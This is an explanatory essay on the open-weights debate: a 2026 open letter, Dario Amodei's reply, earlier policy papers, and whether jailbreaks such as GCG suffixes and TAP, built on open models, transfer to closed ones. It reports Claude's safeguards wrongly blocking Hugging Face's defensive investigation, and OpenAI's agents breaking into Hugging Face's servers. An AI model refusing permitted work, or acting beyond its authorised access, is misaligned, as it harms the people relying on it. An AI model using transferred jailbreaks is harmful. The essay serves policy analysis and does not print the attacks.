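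On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Microsoft's website. CBS News reported more than 70 signatories, and by 3 August there were more than 270. The signatories argue that open models allow "vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across many teams", and compare this with open-source software, which anyone can inspect for faults. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse.

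CBS News reports a case that supports part of their argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate using Claude models. Claude's safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models instead. This shows that defenders sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse, but Hugging Face was defending a computer network, not making a closed model safer.

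Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on its website that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders over attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions.

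Neither the letter nor the main text of Amodei's reply discusses attacks built on open models and used on closed ones, so people who cite either on that question are extending a general claim. Both sides also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the letter's signatories include Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them.

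A company's position on the letter is a poor predictor of how robust its own model is. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, all signed, but their models were at both ends of FAR.AI's ranking.

### Earlier positions

Neither the letter's argument nor Amodei's reply was new. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, and that developers should look for other ways to get the benefits of open release. One concern was that people who had downloaded a model might never install a later fix.

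*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examined the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found that the research available at the time was too limited to measure this risk for most kinds of misuse.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar view in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the benefits of open weights for research and for people with fewer resources, but stresses that developers can't recall the weights, and that users can more easily remove the models' safeguards and run the models without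 monitoring.

### Do the arguments apply to transferred attacks?

The signatories' argument about discovery depends on honest researchers finding a weakness before attackers do, and on companies fixing it soon after. Suppose that without the research, attackers would have found a weakness in month 10 and the company would have fixed it in month 20. If researchers publish it in month 3 and the company fixes it in month 5, attackers have two months to use it instead of ten. But if the company still doesn't fix it until month 20, publication gives attackers seventeen months instead of ten.

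Honest researchers probably found GCG suffixes first, since nobody has reported an earlier criminal use. The leading closed models now resist most of these suffixes, so this looks more like the first case than the second, although the companies' reasons for fixing the problem are unknown. Discovering readable jailbreaks has done little good, because fixing them is the slow step. FAR.AI found many of its techniques on public forums and chat servers, and two companies still hadn't blocked combinations of them.

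The comparison with open-source software also starts to fail when models need to be fixed. A company that runs a closed model can fix it for every customer at once, but people who run a downloaded model have to replace it themselves, as they would with old software. The comparison holds fairly well for prompt injection, because the users are the victims and have a reason to update. It fails for jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker and wants to keep the vulnerable copy. Research on open models can therefore make closed models safer while leaving the open models it used as easy to misuse as before.

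Marginal risk is the most useful of these ideas for judging transferred attacks, because it requires comparing them with what attackers could already do. On GPT-4o, for example, TAP nearly always worked and GCG strings built on Vicuna never did, so someone who could already run TAP gained nothing from the transferred strings. Transferred attacks add more risk when an attacker needs to practise in private, or wants to hijack other people's assistants and can't test each one.

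Developers have other ways to find weaknesses in their models, so defences that come from attacking open models may add little to safety, just as the attacks may add little to risk if attackers have other methods. OpenAI can attack its own weights, hire Gray Swan and read the jailbreaks that people try on ChatGPT every day. A company in that position probably gains little from being able to download Vicuna. University researchers and groups like FAR.AI gain much more, because they have no closed model's weights to study and no other way to check a developer's explanation of why its defences work.
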